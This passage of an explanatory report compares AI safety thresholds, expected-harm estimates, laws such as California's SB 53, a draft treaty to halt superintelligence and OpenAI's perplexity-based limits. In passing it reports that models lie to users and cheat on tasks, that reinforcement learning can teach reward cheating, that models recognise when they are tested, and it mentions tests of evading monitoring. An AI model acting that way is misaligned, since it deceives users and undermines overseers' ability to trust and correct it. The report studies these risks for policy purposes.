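Computing-power thresholds are the easiest to apply, because a developer knows roughly how many calculations a training run will need before it starts. But the number of calculations says nothing directly about harm, and a model can also become more capable when it gets more computing power after training. On one simulated network, AI agents made up to 59% more progress when they could process 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million. (The next section deals with computing-power caps as treaty terms, and with the shared limits based on perplexity that the company proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of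 the future*.)

### How the companies' thresholds compare

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the companies' different wordings into common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. One of the four authors works for the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the campaign for AI red lines. The table uses the paper's wording for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but a newer version of Anthropic's.

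| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; for novel weapons, replaces a scarce specialist | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop highly dangerous new ones |
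| Automated AI research | Replaces the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | AI progress "substantially accelerating" | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The companies agree most closely on existing weapons, where all three worry about people without much expertise. They differ most on cyberattacks, where Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the resulting harm and OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if its developer gave access only to a few trusted customers.

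Two models released in April 2026 show the effect. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether an AI agent can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model High and introduced the safeguards for that level. Anthropic's model did better on the test, but the company's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but its own rules did not require it to.

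### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose comparing AI misuse thresholds by expected harm, the damage from an event multiplied by its probability. This measure puts OpenAI's capability thresholds and Google DeepMind's outcome thresholds in the same unit. It also lets a regulator consider who has access to a model, which a capability test leaves out.

Criminals and terrorists do harm without AI, so the calculation has to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. If AI changes only the chance that an attempt succeeds, the formula is:

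Added expected harm = Σ N × (P₁ − P₀) × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, P₁ is the chance with AI, and h is the damage from one success. Σ sums the results over all the scenarios. AI may also change the number of attempts or the damage from each success. Anterola and colleagues allow for this with a more general version, in which they calculate N × P × h with and without AI and take the difference.

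Suppose a regulator forbids the public release of any model that would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. This figure is invented.

| Scenario | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against small firms | 1,000,000 | 2% | 3% | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Extortion of large companies | 2,000 | 5% | 8% | $5 million | $300 million |
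| Attack on a power grid | 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Total | | | | | $900 million |

These crimes would cause $1.6 billion of expected harm a year without AI and $2.5 billion with it. The model therefore adds $900 million a year, and the company may release it.

Now suppose that with AI, 9% of the extortion attempts succeed instead of 8%, and 0.3% of the attacks on the grid instead of 0.2%. Each change adds $100 million. The total rises to $1.1 billion, and the company may no longer release the model. Experience would not help much in choosing between the two grid figures, because with ten attempts a year, a success rate of 0.2% means one successful attack in 50 years, and 0.3% means one in about 33.

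### From a test score to a dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues start their own estimate with what cybercrime costs the world each year without AI. They use $500 billion, from earlier research that gives a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime.) They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from phishing to disruption of critical infrastructure. For each type, they assume how many extra attempts AI would make possible and how often those would succeed.

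They use the test score as one of these success rates. Because Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, they assume that 60% of the extra attacks on large companies would succeed. This is a big assumption, since a simulated network is not a real company. When they instead multiply estimates for each phase of such an attack, most of them from an expert study of ransomware, they get a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh as high, and they do not resolve the difference.

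The estimated total is $67.9 billion of added harm a year if the public can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Most of this harm comes from phishing and other simple crime, and does not depend on the test result. Under the same assumptions about simple crime, a model that failed the test every time would still add $49.9 billion a year. A limit of $1 billion a year would therefore forbid public access to both models, and the test would not affect the decision.

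The estimate probably errs in both directions. It leaves out AI's help to defenders in finding flaws and filtering out phishing, which makes it too high. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the extra simple crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. It also counts only extra attacks, which makes it too low, because AI also helps with attacks that criminals would have launched anyway. By the paper's figures for one type of phishing, criminals already make 80 million attempts a year, each success costs $10,000, and AI raises the success rate from 10% to 12%. If all of those criminals used AI, that would add another $16 billion.

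The more useful result concerns access. Anterola and colleagues estimate the added harm from the same model under five kinds of release:

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model's files free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
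| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the rows rest on guesses about how well each restriction works. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce misuse to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. An auditor could investigate whether it had done so by checking how often impostors pass the vetting, how often users get around the filters, and how well the company protects the model from theft.

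### The thresholds they propose

The proposed threshold for cyberattacks is based on the test alone. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's rate of completing the 32-step attack, within a budget of 100 million tokens, is above zero. This condition is meant to keep one lucky attempt from triggering the requirement.

This safeguard does not work. With the chosen method, a single success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so one success is always enough to cross the threshold. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row and staying under the threshold, but in 100 attempts it would almost certainly succeed at least once. The proposal calls for evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance but doesn't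 specify a number, and a company would prefer a small one.

Two companies' models had crossed this threshold by April 2026, and Astra has since reached OpenAI's Critical level, so the threshold probably no longer distinguishes between the leading models. Anterola and colleagues also outline higher levels for models that discover unknown flaws or break into well-defended targets, but they don't give these levels an equally definite trigger.

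An attempt to derive a threshold for biological weapons failed because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no success rate to start from, and because no test covers the whole process in a way that other companies could repeat. A 2024 controlled study by the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the AI models of the time. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was below 2.

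They describe a possible future threshold that would apply when AI roughly doubles the chance of success, but only if most of the gain comes from help with the practical stages, not from better information. The second condition is necessary because the probabilities of the stages multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the chance of getting the planning right from 10% to 40%, while the chance of completing the practical work stays at 1%. The overall chance quadruples, from 0.1% to 0.4%, but is still very small. This increase would exceed a threshold based only on the ratio, but might not exceed one based on absolute risk.

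### A threshold on the pace of AI research

Automated AI research needs a different method because it could make every other danger arrive sooner, before defences are ready, rather than lead to one particular kind of harm. There is also no historical precedent from which to estimate probabilities. Anterola and colleagues therefore base the threshold on speed. A company would cross it if, for at least three months, AI made its models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend.

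These numbers are meant to reconcile Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's. If a company progresses at twice the old pace for a year, it makes two years of progress in one, a gain of one year. If it progresses at five times the old pace for three months, it makes 15 months of progress in 3, which is also a gain of one year. Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" is vague enough to fit either case.

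One measure of progress is an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, its best models improved by about 16.4 points a year between early 2024 and early 2025. Mythos Preview scored 161, against 145 for a model released 134 days earlier, a pace of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the old trend, which is below the threshold.

The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only over those periods. A company whose models improved at four times the old pace for ten years would make 40 years of progress without ever crossing a threshold set at five times that pace. Under Anthropic's wording, it would have crossed the threshold at twice the old pace, provided that AI was plausibly the cause. Anthropic's threshold also applies if the company only expects progress to double, while the index measures only past progress. Outsiders usually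 learn a model's score when the company releases the model, so a company could appear to stay under the threshold by not releasing its best models.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, according to Anterola and colleagues. The state's legislature first passed a bill with a figure of 100 people, which suggests that the number was negotiated.

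The two laws specify how severe an incident must be, but not how likely. A one-in-ten chance of killing 60 people and a one-in-a-million chance of doing so both meet the severity threshold, so the distinction between them depends on how "material" is interpreted. The American aviation rule, by contrast, specifies both the failure and its probability.

The figures also do not limit what companies may release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk and penalises them for breaking their own framework, not for exceeding a common threshold. Companies have responded with separate documents for regulators, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May. Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and the company deals with California's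 definition elsewhere. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but would be far smaller than the COVID-scale events in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

The EU's AI Act sets no threshold for deaths or damage. It defines systemic risk by a significant impact on the EU market, which may come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is much broader than the American definitions and could include mass manipulation that injures nobody. The Act's numerical threshold is for computing power. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶, ten times as many.

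The EU's code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, asks them to model systemic risk with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on them. The dollar figures are also hard to compare, because the $67.9 billion estimate adds up a year's losses, mostly from small frauds, while California's $1 billion must come from one incident. A model could therefore add many billions of dollars of harm a year without causing a catastrophe in the legal sense.

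### Military use

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to a military system that a company also offers to civilian customers. SB 53 has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government.

A defence ministry might commission a model that can disable an enemy's power grid. Companies and legislators wrote their thresholds to address this kind of ability in civilian models. The EU's rules would not apply to the military model at all, and the Pentagon's lawful use of one would not count as a catastrophic risk under California law. Humanitarian law would govern a wartime attack with the model, but not a training accident in which it escaped and disabled a grid at home.

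Governments have reasons for these exemptions. EU members have kept responsibility for their own national security, and armies do not want to publish risk reports on their cyber weapons. The Seoul commitments contain no military exemption, so a company that follows them must also apply its thresholds to a general-purpose model for a defence ministry. But the commitments are voluntary and do not bind a ministry that trains its own model.

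### Objections to the numbers

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. One of the main difficulties they describe is that nobody can check the risk models against past events. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes being modelled have not happened, and the models are meant to prevent them. Even for cyberattacks, records rarely show whether the attacker used AI.

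They also criticise phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which companies use to describe help with biological weapons. The phrase identifies the right concern but is as open to dispute as "substantially" in the Beijing red lines. Replacing it with a number would require the data that are missing.

Some modelling choices can change a risk estimate more than any test score. Most risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. If an attack has two steps and an AI model can do each of them 10% of the time, its chance of completing both is 1% if the steps are independent. But if both steps depend on the same skill, an AI model that manages the first will also manage the second, and the chance is 10%. The workshop participants also warned that risk models tend to underestimate the total risk because they cover only the scenarios someone has thought of. Such an underestimate is acceptable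 when comparing two safeguards but dangerous when declaring an AI model safe.

Participants at the French summit also objected that a number can conceal a value judgement. A certain loss of $1 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm. Many people would consider the second much worse, because a society can recover from the first. A limit of $1 billion is also a far larger share of the economy in Rwanda, which signed the governments' statement in Seoul, than in California.

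The best reply is that a company that states no threshold still applies one. When it releases a model, it has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, and when it reports no "meaningful" uplift, someone has decided how much help is too little to matter. Writing the figure down lets other people see and challenge that decision. Some participants at the French summit also pointed out that nuclear power was still new when experts began to discuss thresholds for it.

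A rough estimate may be good enough when it is far from the limit. The $67.9 billion estimate for public access would have to be 68 times too high to fall within a $1 billion limit. The $0.32 billion estimate for vetted customers would exceed that limit if it were about three times too low, which is well within the error of the guesses behind it. A regulator could reasonably act on the first estimate and demand better evidence for the second. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders could already check much of this with standard tests, but no existing body can make every company take them or penalise one whose model is over the limit.

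## Proposed international limits on AI capability

Most of the companies' thresholds require stronger safeguards for a model that crosses them, but don't forbid building it. A ceiling on capability is stricter because it forbids anyone to build a model above a certain level. The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft treaty from November 2025 that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI worldwide, possibly for decades. A year later, OpenAI proposed a ceiling that would rise as developers showed they could control their models.

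### The case for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement of 15 articles, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the articles restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence, mainly large training runs, large clusters of AI chips and some kinds of research.

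The main reason for a halt is that developers cannot choose which goals a model will pursue. Training automatically sets hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Models still lie to users and cheat on tasks even though their developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They point out that nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

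That 10% figure is based on opinions and can't be confirmed by any record of past events. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably think a halt of several decades would sacrifice too much. Scher and colleagues hope that such people might still support the halt, because it would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful models.

They want a global treaty because a halt by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

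### One training run against the limits

The draft defines its limit in terms of computing power. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

| Calculations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |
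| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, more than 10²³ | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. That is three times the proposed limit, so no company could repeat the run. A company that cut the run to 9 × 10²³ calculations would have to give the treaty's technical body access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

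DeepSeek-V3 would remain legal because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. Its owners could train it further using at most 10²³ calculations, about 3% of the number used in its original training.

A company might try to train in secret, but the draft allows unmonitored clusters only up to the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size would take a week to perform 10²² calculations, two years to reach 10²⁴ and six years to repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run. To finish that run in two months, the company would have to hide about 600 chips.

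Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, but they deliberately set the ceiling below the best models of the time. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and forced its signatories to scrap dozens of large ships they already had.

### Chips and research

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras and power meters to check that nobody was training a prohibited model. Where checks were inadequate, the chips would have to stay switched off. (The next section discusses how hard chips and software are to inspect.) The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards. This looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of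 the most advanced AI processors.

These limits would soon fail if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a company could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year with 10²⁴ calculations, exactly the limit. After a little over five years, it would need fewer than 10²² and would not have to report the training. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of these savings at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

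The draft therefore also forbids research on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered chips, and faster AI chips, unless the technical body allows it under supervision. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would be illegal too. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because ideas can't be detected through electricity use. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could explore a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.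 In the United States, such a ban might also violate the right to free speech. Since 1946, the government has treated some nuclear research as secret from the moment of discovery, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it may do so.

### Two countries with a veto

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director could change the computing limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Other states could suggest amendments but could not vote on them.

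This arrangement avoids the problem of the Geneva talks, where any of 128 parties can block a decision, but surprise inspections also need the council's consensus. If American intelligence found signs of a secret data centre in China, China could veto the inspection, and the United States could likewise veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Their draft partly compensates by relying on each country's own intelligence services and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

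A state could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms control. During those months, it would have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The United States could therefore leave only by giving up the computers its AI industry depends on. This requirement would discourage a government from building up its chip industry as a member and then withdrawing. It would also discourage governments from joining at all, because a government that found another member cheating could not leave and catch up.

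North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, and Scher and colleagues admit that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create. One option they mention is switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's computing clusters.

### Force as a last resort

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, must not serve as a pretext for taking territory, and must end once the threat is gone. The party must explain the action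 publicly, and the council reviews it afterwards.

Enforcement like this could start a war. Suppose a country outside the treaty repeats the DeepSeek-V3 run to build an assistant for its hospitals. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limit aims at superintelligence, so the country has met one of the conditions for an attack. The attacker is the first to judge whether bombing the data centre is proportionate. The treaty's parties promise not to treat such a strike as aggression, but the country under attack never made that promise, and it may have nuclear weapons or an ally that has them.

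Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against technologies they fear, and that a clear warning deters better than an unspoken one. They cite the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The air strikes also support the objection, because the two countries bombed Iran again eight months later.

The draft also fits poorly with the law of war. It asks parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but humanitarian law, which would still apply, is stricter. A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and one that trains an AI assistant for hospitals does not obviously do so. Article XII does not explain how attacking such a data centre would be lawful. It also lets a single government decide to attack,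 while an inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China.

### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo useful AI, but reply that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars, even above the limit. This argument was more persuasive in 2025. Since then, OpenAI's general-purpose models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, and a halt at the level of DeepSeek-V3 would probably have prevented that. Exemptions for particular applications would not have helped, because nobody built those models specifically for mathematics.

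Newer models also make the draft treaty less effective. It focuses on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could largely automate that research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more intrusive checks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. Tracking 5,000 researchers is a weaker safeguard if a model can do some of their work. Scher and colleagues would probably see this as a reason to have acted sooner, but a government that wanted to adopt the treaty now would first have to extend it.

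The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide which training methods the world may use, and national agencies would monitor researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious answer to an American who distrusts the government, but it is less useful to Brazil or India, which would have little say in either case. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit other powerful states, but existing members would choose which ones to admit.

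### Calls for a slower pace from inside the companies

In 2026, employees of AI laboratories asked the US government to support international pacing, or coordinated limits on how fast AI advances. The US government can bind every developer in the country and negotiate with China, which employees and companies cannot do.

Some company leaders want a slower pace too. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Less than two months later, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a second essay, Amodei listed five elements that he thinks any law on pacing should contain at a minimum, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

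OpenAI's proposal came in two parts. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text and suggested using this measure to set common limits. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, turned this into two principles: there should be evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. To pass the first limit, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

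Altman and Brockman want these limits even for an AI that shares human aims perfectly, because an AI far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve safety and security. The company reports that the pause set it back against competitors, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

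### How perplexity works

The proposed measure, perplexity, shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. Suppose a model has read "The truck stopped" and the text continues "outside the bakery". Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It gave "outside" a probability of 1/4, "the" 1/2 and "bakery" 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Perplexity is the inverse of the probabilities' geometric mean, so here it is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

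A better model might use an earlier mention of bread to give each of the three words a probability of 1/2. The product is then 1/8 and the perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 becomes 1.39 and 2 becomes 0.69.

OpenAI tests its models on code from its own files that it keeps out of their training. Log-perplexity on this code has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He has not proposed a figure or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

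Even so, a limit in that range could matter soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace, but between five and six months at the new one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement, but thezvi doubts this.

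A limit based on perplexity can catch advances that a limit on computing power misses, because a better training method lowers perplexity even if the company uses no more chips. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's law on the most advanced models applies only above that number, so it may already miss some of them.

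### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offers to work on shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well, which can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity.

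The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness and wanted to use perplexity alongside other measurements, so the two men disagree more about how much weight to give the number than about the facts.

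Kaplan also warns that companies would find ways to game the measure. One possibility follows from the bakery example, because each developer decides how to cut text into tokens. If a developer cuts the same three words into six tokens and the model still gives the whole phrase a probability of 1/64, the perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2 instead of 4. The score has halved although the model predicts the text as well as before. A developer who wanted to stay within a limit would use longer tokens to raise the score. Regulators could prevent this by measuring perplexity per character instead of per token, but they would also have to agree on the test text and keep it out of every company's training data.

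Kaplan's other concern is that companies under such a limit would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat to earn it. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on the first stage of training might therefore favour models that behave worse. Kaplan concedes that these scores are hard to interpret, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

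He would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He also suggests that a company wait before using a new model internally to build the next one. These measures would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into an international agreement, because the parties would have to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

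### Fixed and rising ceilings

The draft treaty puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to raise its limits. The limits would stay until, for example, researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and agreed on which methods work. The technical body could propose a higher limit, but the United States and China would both have to accept it, so neither could raise the limit alone, even for a model it thought was safe.

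OpenAI's ceiling would let progress continue in steps, so people would lose fewer of the benefits. But OpenAI does not say who would judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Pachocki describes an industry standard that developers commit to. If each developer judged its own model, it would have a strong financial incentive to approve it, having spent so much on it. Auditors would help, but a company that invites them can restrict what they publish. For example, Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report because the details were commercially sensitive and might have helped others to go faster.

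A limit that rises over time also needs to rise in small steps, because nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which level. If each step lowered the permitted log-perplexity by 0.02, OpenAI would reach a new limit about every seven weeks at the pace of 2026, and each time someone would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The risk would also differ between steps of the same size. Part of any text is impossible to predict, which sets a floor on log-perplexity, and Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence.

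Neither proposal names a government that has endorsed it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were not worried enough to agree to a halt. The Trump administration has since encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, and neither Trump nor Xi has proposed a ceiling in their talks on AI. Altman hopes to build on the White House Accords, under which American companies agreed to develop safety standards, but the accords do not officially endorse his limits.

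Scher and colleagues also describe how the two governments could move toward the treaty gradually. The governments would begin with joint declarations and direct lines of communication, then notify each other of large training runs, and only then accept limits. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September resembles the direct lines of communication. Before they could notify each other of large training runs, each government would have to know what its own companies were training.

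## Obstacles to agreement across the seven cases

A government that does not know what its own companies are training cannot assure a rival that they are keeping to a limit. The last column of the table shows that most of the seven attempts have some version of this problem.

| Attempt | What it limits | How precise it is | Does it bind? | Who accepts it | How anyone would find a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
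| UN expert text, September 2026 | Use of autonomous weapons | Detailed description of the weapons; no figures for area, time or number of attacks | No | The CCW's expert group, including the United States, Russia and China | Investigation after an attack |
| Treaty mandate, November 2026 | Nothing yet | Clear deadline (2028); content and legal form open | No | CCW parties, by consensus | No rule to break yet |
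| Declarations on military AI | Preparation and use | Fairly specific on training and testing, vague on human judgement | No | 47 states (Political Declaration, 2023); 45 (A Coruña) | Each army's own auditors |
| US–China understandings | Use of nuclear weapons; by the American account, military decisions in general | Nuclear promise fairly clear; "involved" and "major" undefined | No | Both governments for nuclear weapons; China has not confirmed the rest | Intelligence services, or an inquiry after an incident |
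| Scientists' red lines | Mostly capability and behaviour, some uses | Names the dangers but lacks agreed tests | No | Scientists, campaigners and some company staff; no government | Tests before release, or an incident |
| Numerical thresholds | Risk and capability | From exact (number of calculations) to vague ("substantially") | Company policies do not; EU, California and New York laws do | Individual companies and legislatures | Mostly the companies' own tests |
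| Capability limits | Capability, through computing power or perplexity | Exact in the draft treaty; OpenAI has given no figure | The draft treaty would | No government | Chip counts and inspections, if anyone set them up |

Rival powers have so far agreed only on how they may use AI, and none of those agreements provides for inspections. The draft treaty on superintelligence has the most precise limit and the most thorough checks, but no government has endorsed it. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) offer a partial explanation in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*. They argue that a norm changes what states do only if states are willing to adopt it, others can verify compliance and someone can enforce it. States can easily make promises that nobody can verify, and some do so for their reputation without changing their behavior.

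### Identical drones, different software

Suppose an inspector visits the brigade from the earlier sections and finds two drones with the same motor, camera, chip and warhead. Only one needs an operator to approve its target. The difference may be a single setting in a file, which a soldier could change during a short break in the inspection.

Compliance is harder to verify for AI than it was for missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) illustrates this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons that inspectors could tell apart with a radiation detector. Experts from either side could check a neutron reading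 against an objective standard. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its outputs, but not reliably enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

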